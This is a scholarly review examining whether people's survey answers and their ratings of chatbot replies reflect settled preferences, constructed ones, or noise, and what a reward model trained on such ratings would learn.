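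This evidence is weakened by the possibility that remarks follow from answers as well as produce them. Remarks people made after answering correlated with their answers at about 0.70, compared with about 0.40 for remarks they made beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to recording errors, but people who have just taken a side may also look for reasons to justify it. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park had argued that people often recall a conclusion they reached long ago, in which case the thoughts they report need not match the answer. The correlations are evidence against that view as a general account of political answers, though Zaller and Feldman accept that the correlations don't prove the thoughts came first.

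Varying the question order is a cleaner test, because the researcher controls it. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure rose to 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The first question presumably made people think of fairness. It can hardly have created that value in a third of the sample, so people seem to have formed a new answer from a value they already held.

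The store model also predicts that such a question could sway someone who is evenly divided but should not sway someone whose considerations nearly all agree, because it adds only one consideration. Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found this pattern. Among people who said that an issue was very important to them and that they had mixed feelings about it, changing the earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points, and by as much as 36 on defence spending. Other people's answers did not move. If non-attitudes caused the effect, it should have been concentrated among people who did not care about the issue.

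Other tests have given the theory weaker support. If a question supplies the considerations, people should answer it more consistently, because they no longer depend on what happens to come to mind. In *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, Zaller (1990) compared questions that suggested how to think about an issue with versions that left the suggestions out. The suggestions changed the level of support on two of four issues, but he found only modest evidence that they made answers more stable. Much later, Zaller wrote that the 1992 book in which he developed the theory leaves out some attitudes that are less conventional and harder to shape.

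### Confidence as a clue to the store

Political questions are abstract, and many people rarely think about them. *Confidence in Personal Preferences* (Koriat, 2012) applied a similar theory to everyday tastes. Koriat gave 60 questions to 41 students in Haifa, such as whether they would rather adopt a dog or a cat, or visit Jerusalem or Tel Aviv. The students answered the set five times, on two days a week apart, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

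In Koriat's model, a person draws a small sample of considerations, images and associations. She stops early if three in a row favour the same option, and otherwise stops at seven. Her confidence depends on how well the sample agrees. Suppose 70% of the considerations she could draw favour dogs over cats, and she draws seven. There is a 33% chance that at least six will favour dogs, but only a 0.4% chance that at least six will favour cats. She will sometimes choose cats, but she will rarely feel sure about it.

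The students' confidence followed this pattern. When a student gave one answer four times and the other once, confidence averaged 69 for the usual answer and 41 for the exception. All 26 students who could be compared were, on average, more confident in their usual answers. First-round confidence also predicted later choices. It averaged 82 for choices that students repeated at least twice in the next four rounds, and 51 for choices they repeated once or never. The students gave these first-round ratings before any question was repeated, so seeing a question again can't have made them confident.

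Koriat's results are hard to explain if people answer by tossing a mental coin. Someone who tosses a coin five times may easily get four heads and one tail, but she has no reason to feel less sure about the tail. Thurstone's model can explain the results much more easily. If a person's reactions vary around a fixed value, then when she chooses the worse option, her reaction will usually favour it only slightly. Her confidence will therefore be low if it depends on the strength of the reaction. The results support a lasting centre with variation around it, but they do not show whether the variation comes from sampling different considerations each time or from noise in a settled preference.

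They also fit poorly with one of Zaller and Feldman's findings. In Koriat's model, agreement among the considerations in a single sample is a sign that the answer will last. But Zaller and Feldman found that the consistency of a person's remarks within one interview barely predicted whether she would change her answer by the next. The vacillating teacher sounded certain both times. Once she took a question about spending to be about schools, other considerations may not have come to mind. People choosing between a dog and a cat probably understand the question the same way each time, so one sample better represents the rest of their considerations.

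In Koriat's study, the students repeated their first answer 97% of the time on average. That leaves little retest inconsistency to explain, and it supports Slovic's caution that his thesis was about complex and unfamiliar choices.

### Preferences that stretch and return

Experiments on job choices suggest that choosing also changes the store a person samples, which has so far been treated as fixed. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students in Los Angeles to imagine looking for their first job. The students rated how desirable they found various features, such as a private office or a long commute. They then chose between two offers. One paid $39,400, with little holiday, a private office and an 18-minute commute. The other paid $40,800, with more holiday, a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

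After choosing, the students rated the same features again. Those who had chosen the better-paid job now liked the salary more and minded the cubicle less, and those who had chosen the other job shifted the opposite way. On a scale from −5 to +5, the ratings favoured the chosen job by 0.41 points before the choice, 0.95 just after it and 0.10 a week later, which was not significantly different from the level before the choice. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, the ratings returned to about their starting level within 15 minutes in three of the four groups. Students who had chosen the better-paid job in the first pair were the exception, and Simon and colleagues had no firm explanation.

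In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people faced the same choice twice, six to eight weeks apart. Between the two tasks, their ratings of the features returned to near their original levels. During the second task, the ratings shifted again to support whichever option they chose that time. The paper compares preferences to an elastic material, which stretches under pressure and returns to its resting shape.

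Random noise around a settled preference wouldn't explain why ratings move towards whichever option the person is choosing. But if people had no preferences beforehand, their ratings would have no level to return to after two months. The results suggest that people have lasting attitudes to salaries and commutes, and that a temporary adjustment makes a close decision feel clear.

Ratings could also appear to shift in support of a choice without the choice affecting them. A student's concern for money might vary from day to day, as in Bhatia and Loomes's preference noise. On a day when it is high, she takes the better-paid job and rates salary as very desirable. Once her concern returns to normal weeks later, her ratings would appear to have shifted to support the choice, when her concern for money that day had influenced both. To rule this out, a researcher has to influence the choice from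 outside. *The Elasticity of Preferences* did so in its second study by making one option more or less favourable, and found a similar pattern. That change didn't depend on how much each person cared about money that day, so at least part of the shift probably follows from the choice.

Simon and colleagues stress that students' first ratings already leaned slightly towards the job they later took, so choosing a job exaggerated a preference rather than reversing it. They also note that the second questionnaire named the employer beside each feature, which may have led some students to judge the cubicle together with that job's salary.

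By contrast, about half of the effect of Yoon and Fong's price anchors remained after eight weeks. One possible reason is that students already knew roughly how much they disliked commuting, so their ratings could return to that level, whereas few people have a settled price in mind for a keyboard.

If elasticity is common, asking people to explain their choices won't show which of two conflicting answers is the real one. The loan rater could give sincere reasons for preferring the warm reply on Monday and equally sincere reasons for preferring the blunt one on Thursday, because each day the process of choosing would have strengthened the reasons for her choice.

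### Do people have preferences waiting to be found?

Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar who had produced well-known evidence of construction, argued in 2008 that his field had taken the idea too far. Researchers usually demonstrate construction with tasks in which people can't judge each option by itself, so they use whatever comparison the experimenter supplies. A shopper who can't tell whether a "medium" pillow will suit her may pick it because it lies between a soft one and a firm one. Her choice then depends on what else is on the shelf, but we can infer little from it about how she will feel about the pillow after using it.

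Simonson proposed that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have not yet encountered. Someone may be disposed to enjoy a fruit she has never tried. James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that such preferences are nearly impossible to prove or disprove, since a researcher can always say after the fact that a lasting taste was there all along. They thought it more useful to ask when constructed preferences become stable.

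The two sides disagree less about behaviour than about what counts as a preference. A person's disposition to enjoy a fruit is lasting, but it isn't a settled preference, because she may never have heard of the fruit. It could still determine the preference she forms after tasting it. Simonson's objection that the tasks are unusual is stronger. Much of the evidence for construction comes from tasks involving lotteries, unpleasant noises and imaginary diseases, whereas Koriat's students were hardly ever inconsistent about dogs and cats. But they answered identical questions each time, and answers constructed from lasting attitudes would also be stable under those conditions.

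Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, argue that people construct preferences when a kind of product is new to them and gradually develop stable ones. For example, a first-time parent may not know whether to prefer a heavy pram because it is steady or a light one because it is easy to push, but will know after owning a heavy one.

In their first study, Hoeffler and Ariely divided 84 students into four groups and used annoying sounds that varied in loudness, length and the number of points each earned. One group only read descriptions of the sounds, and another also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points. The fourth made hard choices, for instance between a louder sound with more points and a quieter one with fewer. Every student then chose one sound from each of the 45 possible pairs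 of ten new sounds, and finally rated all ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student's choices contradicted her later ratings.

They conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest. The evidence is mixed. The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of contradictions, but in the three groups that had not practised hard choices, contradictions became significantly rarer as students worked through the 45 pairs, which all involved trade-offs. The result for confidence is clearer, and it complicates Koriat's account. Students who had practised on hard choices were the least confident in their later preferences. Those who had practised on easy ones were the most confident, apparently because they had learned that choosing was easy, though not what they wanted.

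In another study, 39 students made 12 choices, each from three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random picks would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students began close to random and became somewhat more consistent. But the later choices were also closer in time to the ratings, so they would match the ratings better even if the students' preferences drifted throughout.

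In 2008, On Amir and Jonathan Levav questioned what people learn from this kind of practice. They found that people who chose repeatedly in one context became consistent in that context, but the consistency did not reliably carry over when the context changed. For example, a shopper who repeatedly sees two laptops beside a third that is clearly worse than one of them may learn to pick the one that is clearly better than the third. She will look consistent, but she hasn't learned how much money she would give up for more memory, and this will show when she chooses from a different set of laptops.

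In 1996 the economist Charles Plott, who had tried to discredit preference reversals and ended up confirming them, proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need experience, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reveal them. On this view, people choose impulsively at first, and their later choices come closer to what they wanted all along. If so, inexperienced students' answers to hypothetical questions would show little about the preferences of practised shoppers.

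Choices that become stable with practice are equally consistent with people discovering a preference they already had and with practice creating one. If the preference already existed, different kinds of practice should lead the same person to it, whereas a preference created by practice should depend on the kind of practice.

The evidence leans towards the second possibility, at least for unfamiliar goods. Amir and Levav's participants learned something specific to the context. In Ariely and colleagues' auctions, the bids of the two anchor groups did not converge with practice. The markets that eliminated preference reversals fit Plott's view better, but they also penalised inconsistency.

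Practice can also change what people like. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of beer drinkers who start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. It would be odd to say they had preferred bitter beer all along and only later discovered it.

### What the middle position predicts

If people construct answers from a lasting store of considerations, an average of their answers over many contexts should be a good guide to the person, even though a single answer is a poor one. Suppose the loan rater has ten considerations about the two replies, six in favour of warm reply A and four in favour of blunt reply B, and she answers from whichever one comes to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, she chooses A 60% of the time and contradicts herself on 48% of pairs of occasions.

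Now suppose that her store of considerations stays the same, but some become more likely to come to mind. After she reads forty long replies, two of the considerations for B become three times as likely to do so. Their combined weight rises from 2 to 6, so the total weights are 6 for A and 8 for B, and she chooses A 43% of the time. After a family quarrel, two of the considerations for A become three times as likely instead. The total weights are then 10 for A and 4 for B, and she chooses A 71% of the time.

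A researcher who collects a hundred answers after long replies will conclude that she chooses A about 43% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. More answers in that context will bring the estimate closer to 43%, not to 60%.

If she answers equally often in both contexts, she will choose A 57% of the time, and will do so again next year if her store and the mix of contexts stay the same. A second rater with four considerations for A and six for B will choose A 43% of the time in the same two contexts. This difference lasts because their stores differ. If people constructed answers from the context alone, two people who answered in the same contexts would have the same average, and their earlier answers would not predict any difference between them years later. In Converse's panel, earlier answers did predict differences between people, even after four years.

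The first rater's 57% is stable only for that mix of contexts. If she makes nine-tenths of her judgments after long replies, her average falls to 46%, and she appears to prefer B.

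## What do repeated judgments of AI outputs show?

Companies rarely ask a rater to judge the same output twice, so most human feedback datasets can't be used to check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets in which the same person had scored identical or very similar material more than once, both much larger than the retest of chatbot replies in which ten people repeated 68% of their answers. They use these datasets to argue that much human feedback doesn't record preferences at all.

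They add two types of response to non-attitudes and constructed preferences, and recommend a different treatment for each of the four:

- **Non-attitude:** developers should drop it or give it less weight.
- **Constructed preference:** developers should improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously.
- **Measurement artifact:** it arises when a rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the reply, so developers should fix the instructions or screen the raters.
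- **Genuine preference:** it is a real attitude, though perhaps not a fully formed one, and developers should train on it.

The list has no clear place for ordinary noise. A rater may have a settled view of a reply and score it 70 one day and 88 the next because she doesn't use a 100-point scale precisely. Her answers are inconsistent even though she understood the task and has a fully formed preference. Anyone who sorts inconsistent answers into these four types will therefore tend to find few settled preferences.

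### Identical replies with different scores

The first dataset, PRISM, contains 8,011 live conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the replies (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). The researchers steered participants towards controversial subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored replies to nearly identical messages, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

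The paper reports that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, but that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of her own pairs. It concludes that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few unreliable people. Both figures could be right for the same 683 pairs if a few very consistent raters supplied most of them. But the median probably describes a larger pool reported in an appendix. With the same similarity threshold, that pool has 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

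The average gap between scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues report as 23.7 points, suggests the same thing. If 547 of the 683 pairs differed by less than 15 points, the other 136 would have to differ by at least 58 points on average to produce that figure. The 44 of them that the researchers examined most closely differed by an average of only 35 points.

The difference between the pools matters because many of the pairs are not repeated judgments of the same reply. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical messages but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 70, the rater scored two different replies to the same message, and giving 80 to a good reply and 40 to a poor one is not inconsistent. The larger pool probably contains many such pairs too, since PRISM's designers wanted people to compare models. The 56.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the typical rater contradicts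 herself.

Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the message, the reply and the model were the same. That left 44 cases, in which the same person's scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as measurement artifacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unformed preference.

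These percentages describe only answers that changed by 15 points or more. They don't show how often people change their answers or what share of all feedback consists of non-attitudes, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate either. The researchers chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in a rater's scores. If those changes follow a normal curve, about a third will exceed one standard deviation even if they are all noise.

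The classes also follow largely from the subject of the conversation.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artifact | Genuine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral and political | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as evidence that their types capture real differences. But they used the content to assign the types, so a strong association was likely even if the types didn't reflect real differences in how the raters thought. The average gap was 36.5 points for non-attitudes and 33.1 for constructed preferences, so the scores hardly distinguish the two main types. The researchers acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the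 same to an observer.

Ghafouri and colleagues' reasoning seems weakest for factual questions. One person gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache (a container that hobbyists hide for others to find). They call this a non-attitude because the reply's quality could not explain the swing. But most people who ask a factual question already preferred a correct answer to a wrong one before asking. If the reply was plainly good, the score of 15 looks more like noise around a settled preference, caused by a slip or a misreading.

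Even the greeting is ambiguous, because a person may be sure that the reply is adequate but have no fixed idea of what score an adequate greeting deserves. She could give it 100 because it has no faults, or 50 because it has no particular merits. Four of the nine PRISM cases that the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. That score might mean that the person had no view, or that she didn't move the slider.

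The conversations may also have differed, because the comparison matched the message, the reply and the model, but not the earlier conversation. "Yes, I think it would be best to change the topic" is a sensible reply to someone who is upset but evasive if the person wants an argument, so even someone with settled preferences could score it differently in two conversations.

### The same request in different words

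The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. They considered three pairs equivalent in meaning and expected one request in each of the other four to seem more harmful. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, 16 to 30 points apart in 12.5%, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. The researchers call the last group strongly inconsistent and interpret it as evidence of constructed preferences.

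The three pairs differ in an informative way.

| Subject of the equivalent pair | People | Average scores | More than 30 points apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

More than a fifth of people gave very different scores to the two requests about an app, but their changes mostly cancelled out, and the averages differed by only 1.1 points. Random noise would produce this result, but so would people forming their preferences when asked, based on considerations that vary from person to person. No group scored identical wording twice, so we can't tell how many of these people would have changed their scores anyway.

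The reactor pair is better evidence for an effect of wording, because the average fell by almost 15 points. One person gave the two versions 100 and 0. The version with the higher average was a request for a way to override the controls while ignoring alarms. The other was a request for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Someone who doesn't know how a reactor works may think the second request is about efficiency. She could be certain that sabotaging a reactor is harmful but not recognise sabotage when it is described in technical language. In that case, the wording changed her understanding of the request rather than her values, as it may have done for some readers of the disease problem.

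On the four pairs that were not equivalent, people scored the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that these are non-attitudes, since no coherent set of values would produce them. But on the equivalent pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of cases, or about 15% in each direction if the changes were evenly split. Differences this large in that direction were therefore about half as common when the requests were not equivalent. People clicking at random would have produced them equally often on both kinds of pair.

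A follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants. Two of them (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more when the wording changed.

### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points lower than the other half, and that inconsistency correlated with average harm scores at −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency goes with a more permissive attitude to harm, rather than being symmetric noise. If so, averaging everyone's answers would make the result more permissive.

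In this analysis, however, they don't measure inconsistency by repeating a question. They sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculate

inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of her scores

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. But requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. A careful rater who gives 20 to a mild request about privacy and 80 to a serious one will raise her ratio, while a rater who gives both 80 will lower hers. A high ratio can therefore reflect real differences between requests rather than inconsistency.

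The ceiling of the scale may also contribute to the correlation, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't discuss this. A rater who considers nearly everything dangerous will give scores close to the maximum of 100, which leaves them little room to vary. Dividing by the variance of her other scores only partly corrects for this.

Suppose two raters never contradict themselves and rank every request in the same order. Three-quarters of the requests concern weapons and the rest are harmless. Both raters give the harmless requests 0. The lenient rater gives the weapons requests 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90, equally often. The strict rater adds 30 points to each of these scores, up to the scale's limit of 100, so she gives 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The lenient rater's variance is 200 within the weapons theme and 1,069 overall, so the ratio of the first to the second is 0.19. The strict rater's variances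 are 64 and 1,705, so her ratio is 0.04. Without the upper limit, her ratio would be 0.10.

The strict rater looks about five times as consistent, although neither rater ever wavers. Some of the difference comes from the ceiling and some from the wider gap between her scores for harmful and harmless requests. The example exaggerates the effect, since the real ratios were much closer to 1. Measuring how much of the correlation this effect explains would require the individual scores. The correlation doesn't establish that people with unstable preferences are more permissive.

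The same problem affects the paper's most striking result, that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random from the full group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half, and called a request harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. The more consistent half's verdict differed from the full group's on 17 requests, and the less consistent half's differed on 11.

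The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%. Seventeen would be 18.6% of about 91 requests, while 28, the sum of the two counts, would be 18.6% of about 150. The filter also removed the more permissive half of the raters, which would tip borderline requests towards "harmful" even if those raters' scores were stable. Removing a random half of the raters for comparison would show how many verdicts change simply because fewer people are voting.

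The paper offers more useful evidence against carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues write that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and found that age, education, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted the ratio. The ratio varied more between themes than between people. This makes a few bad raters an unlikely cause, but the ratio would also vary this way if some themes contain a wider mix of mild and serious requests than others.

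### Defending a choice one did not make

Another way to test for a settled preference is to tell a person that she preferred the option she rejected and see whether she objects. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness".

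Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed only the reply they had rejected, labeled "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Participants did not say anything was wrong in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 did not say so on any of their four.

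In one trial, a participant chose a reply explaining how the planet Venus might have come to be associated with Lucifer. The reply swapped in for it claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised this reply for giving "specific and accurate information" about the brightest object in the sky.

The 91% figure is not an estimate of how many ordinary labels are wrong, because companies don't normally swap people's answers, and each participant's original click recorded her preference at that moment. Wu separately tested how reversing some of a reward model's training labels affects it, but that experiment doesn't show how often raters' labels are unreliable.

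A participant who doesn't mention a swap may still have had a preference. She may have preferred the first reply but forgotten its wording. Two chatbot replies to the same question are often similar, and she could compare the one on the screen only with her memory of the other. She may also have noticed the swap but not mentioned it because she thought it was a technical fault or worried about not being paid.

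People's written justifications help to separate these possibilities. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by the reply each one fitted, and checked the results by hand.

| Justification | Trials | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Says that this is not the reply the participant chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the reply she originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the reply that replaced it | 42 | 21.0% |
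| Too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

In 87 trials (43.5%), participants either objected or gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Excluding vague answers, this was about twice the number of trials in which they adopted the new reply. Wu interprets the 69 cases in which participants gave reasons for their original choice without objecting as implicit detection. Some of these participants may instead have written down reasons they already had in mind without reading the page. Either way, they retained something about their original choice for at least a few seconds, so these trials don't support the idea that people had clicked at random.

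There are also signs that some people notice swaps without saying so. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, although the questions may have prompted some of them to work it out. Wu cites a 2025 study by Grassi and colleagues, who measured people's pupils during a similar task and suggested that some had noticed swaps they did not report. Wu argues that this does not affect training, since a company records only the label. It does matter a great deal, though, when judging whether the rater had a preference.

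The 42 trials in which people adopted the new reply come closest to showing that preferences were constructed. But participants in those trials had to find something good about a text, and doing so doesn't mean they would now choose it. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which suggests that many pairs were close. Someone who had always valued two replies almost equally could sincerely defend either one.

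Detection rates vary with the subject, which gives some support to the idea that settled views make swaps easier to notice. In a study of moral attitudes by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at the time, compared with 9% for chatbot replies. But the tasks differed in other ways, and people may remember their own moral positions better than a chatbot's reply.

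The strongest evidence from choice blindness concerns later choices. Wu reports that in a 2014 study by Johansson and colleagues, swapped preferences for faces carried over into people's subsequent choices, and that in earlier work by the same group, secretly reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. If inconsistent answers were only noise around a settled preference, an experimenter's trick should not affect which face a person likes. Later choices also shift predictably towards the option the person believes she chose. She might be trying to be consistent, but even then her later choice depends partly on a false belief about the earlier one.

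Wu did not ask participants to judge the swapped pairs again, so it is unknown whether those who defended the reply they had not chosen would have chosen it the next time. That result would matter most for reward learning.

### Repeated choices between kidney patients

The largest repeated study of feedback intended for AI is *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). Its participants judged imaginary patients rather than AI outputs, choosing which of two should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list, their children and their past crimes. Developers could use such answers to build a system that allocates organs according to people's moral views.

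Each session contained 60 comparisons, and sessions were about two days apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the side on which each patient appeared so that people would not recognise the repeated comparisons. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

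That measure makes people look more consistent than a simple retest would. If each person departed from her usual answer 20% of the time, about a third of all pairs of answers would differ, much as in the chatbot retest. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six answers would depart from her usual answer only 34% of the time on average, not 50%, because her "usual" answer is whichever came up more often. The least consistent comparisons are therefore closer to coin-tossing than the 20% figure suggests.

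People changed their answers more when the comparison involved more trade-offs and when a statistical model of their other choices put the two patients close together. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random noise, because they depend on how difficult people find the decision. But noise models such as Thurstone's also predict that people change their answers more when the decision is difficult.

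Part of the association may result from how the researchers calculated difficulty. They used each person's weights in a Bradley–Terry model, and someone who answers erratically gets small weights, so all comparisons look difficult for her, whatever she thinks of the patients.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, avoided that problem in a smaller study by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Stability still correlated with the distance between two patients, at 0.43 on the controversial comparisons. They ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. In the larger experiment, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when people disagreed. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated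 comparison.

This study rules out slips of the mouse as the main cause. After each choice in the larger experiment, a window told participants which patient was about to get the kidney and let them go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, while departures ran at 12% to 14%. Haste doesn't explain the departures well either, because unusual answers took longer than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one comparison. Longer deliberation fits a person who is working out a new answer, but drift-diffusion models also predict slow decisions when two options have similar values.

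Both teams then tested whether people's way of deciding had changed by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session and comparing the models' predictions. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between the predictions fell as the time between sessions increased, but only weakly (correlation −0.12).

Much of the apparent change comes from fitting models to small samples. Boerstler and colleagues showed this by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without error. In the larger experiment, models fitted to different sessions made the same prediction 89% of the time for these simulated participants and 83% of the time for real people. Model error therefore produced about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement. Noise in real people's answers would add more disagreement, even if their preferences stayed the same.

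The division of participants into groups needs similar caution. Keswani and colleagues identify 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, and report that the weights these people gave to the patients' features shifted more and more over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But this measure is a running total of the changes between sessions, which can only grow. Stronger evidence is that models trained on one session made more errors about this group's later choices as the number of intervening questions rose, a trend that was significant for three of the four sessions used for training. Constant noise around a fixed preference would keep the error rate steady, but growing fatigue or a real change in a settled preference could raise it.

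The most stable group relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have been tired or may have been forming a clearer preference through practice, as Hoeffler and Ariely proposed, but the choices alone don't show which.

### The missing experiment

Most of these results fit both construction and random noise. People change their scores and choices, more often when the options are close or the task is unclear. Only a few results favour construction: the lower harm scores for the second reactor request, the effect of swapped faces on later choices, and perhaps the growing errors in predicting the unstable kidney group. Of these, only the reactor result comes from judgments of material written for or by a chatbot, and it involves a single pair of requests that people may not have understood in the same way.

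None of these studies shows the same people identical AI outputs more than once while randomly varying something that shouldn't affect their judgments. PRISM contains identical outputs but doesn't control the circumstances in which people see them again. PluriHarms varies the wording but never repeats a version to the same person. Wu lists test–retest stability as future work.

An irrelevant cue can strongly affect choices between identical options. In an older experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked people which was best. Wu reports that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The kidney studies also contain random cues, because the researchers shuffled the position of the patients and the order of the facts to disguise the repeats. They could use this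 shuffling to test whether, for instance, a person favours the patient who does better on whichever fact comes first.

A researcher could show the loan rater the warm reply A and the blunt reply B on two occasions. Each time, a coin toss would decide whether she first judged several long replies or several short ones on other subjects. Some raters would get the same preparation both times, and others would get different ones. The table shows what would happen if she chose A 60% of the time on average and the preparation had no effect, a modest effect or a large one.

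| Chooses A after long replies | Chooses A after short replies | Answers differ, same preparation | Answers differ, different preparation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| 55% | 65% | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| 40% | 80% | 40% | 56% |

A ten-point effect on her choices would change the rate of disagreement by only one point. Detecting that change at the usual 5% significance and 80% power would take about 78,000 pairs of answers. Detecting the ten-point effect directly, by comparing how often raters chose A after each preparation, would take only about 750 independent judgments. A retest rate alone therefore provides little information, because a cue can push people's answers in a predictable direction and leave the amount of inconsistency almost unchanged.

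Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating task would add only $250 to the cost. The cue has to be plainly irrelevant, or a change of answer might reflect something the rater reasonably learned from it. She should also judge the pair again some weeks later without any preparation. If the effect disappeared, the cue might only have distorted her report of a preference she already had. A brief distortion would be a much less likely explanation if some of the effect remained, as it did with the price anchors.

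## What would a reward model learn if raters had no prior preference?

Even without that experiment, we can work out what a reward model would learn from each kind of rater. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if a share p of the labels favour reply X over reply Y, the best-fitting lead of X over Y is

log(p / (1 − p))

A share of 50% gives a lead of 0, 70% gives 0.85 and 90% gives 2.20. A real reward model has to fit thousands of other pairs with the same network, so its scores will differ somewhat, but more data would push them toward these values.

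### Settled preferences and random clicks

Suppose a rater has always preferred X, but slips and misreadings leave her choosing it only 70% of the time. X's estimated lead will usually be within about 0.43 of 0.85 after 100 labels, and within 0.04 after 10,000. More labels make it more certain that X ranks first, which is correct.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that a rater judges each reply by its average value to her plus a random error, with errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. With enough comparisons, training then ranks the replies by their average values.

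Even symmetric errors can make the ranking wrong if they are larger for some replies than for others. In a simplified version of one of their examples, reply P is worth 0.9, but it is so technical that raters rate it 0 half the time and 1.8 the other half. Replies Q and R are worth 0.7 and 0.5, and raters always judge them correctly. P beats each of the others half the time, while Q beats R every time. Training therefore ranks Q first, although P is the best reply, and more labels will not correct the mistake.

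If raters have non-attitudes and click at random, X's share of the labels approaches 50% and its lead in log-odds approaches 0. Random clicks mixed with real preferences shrink the lead but don't reverse it. If half the labels are random and the other half favour X by 90 to 10, X receives 70% of all labels and leads by 0.85 instead of 2.20.

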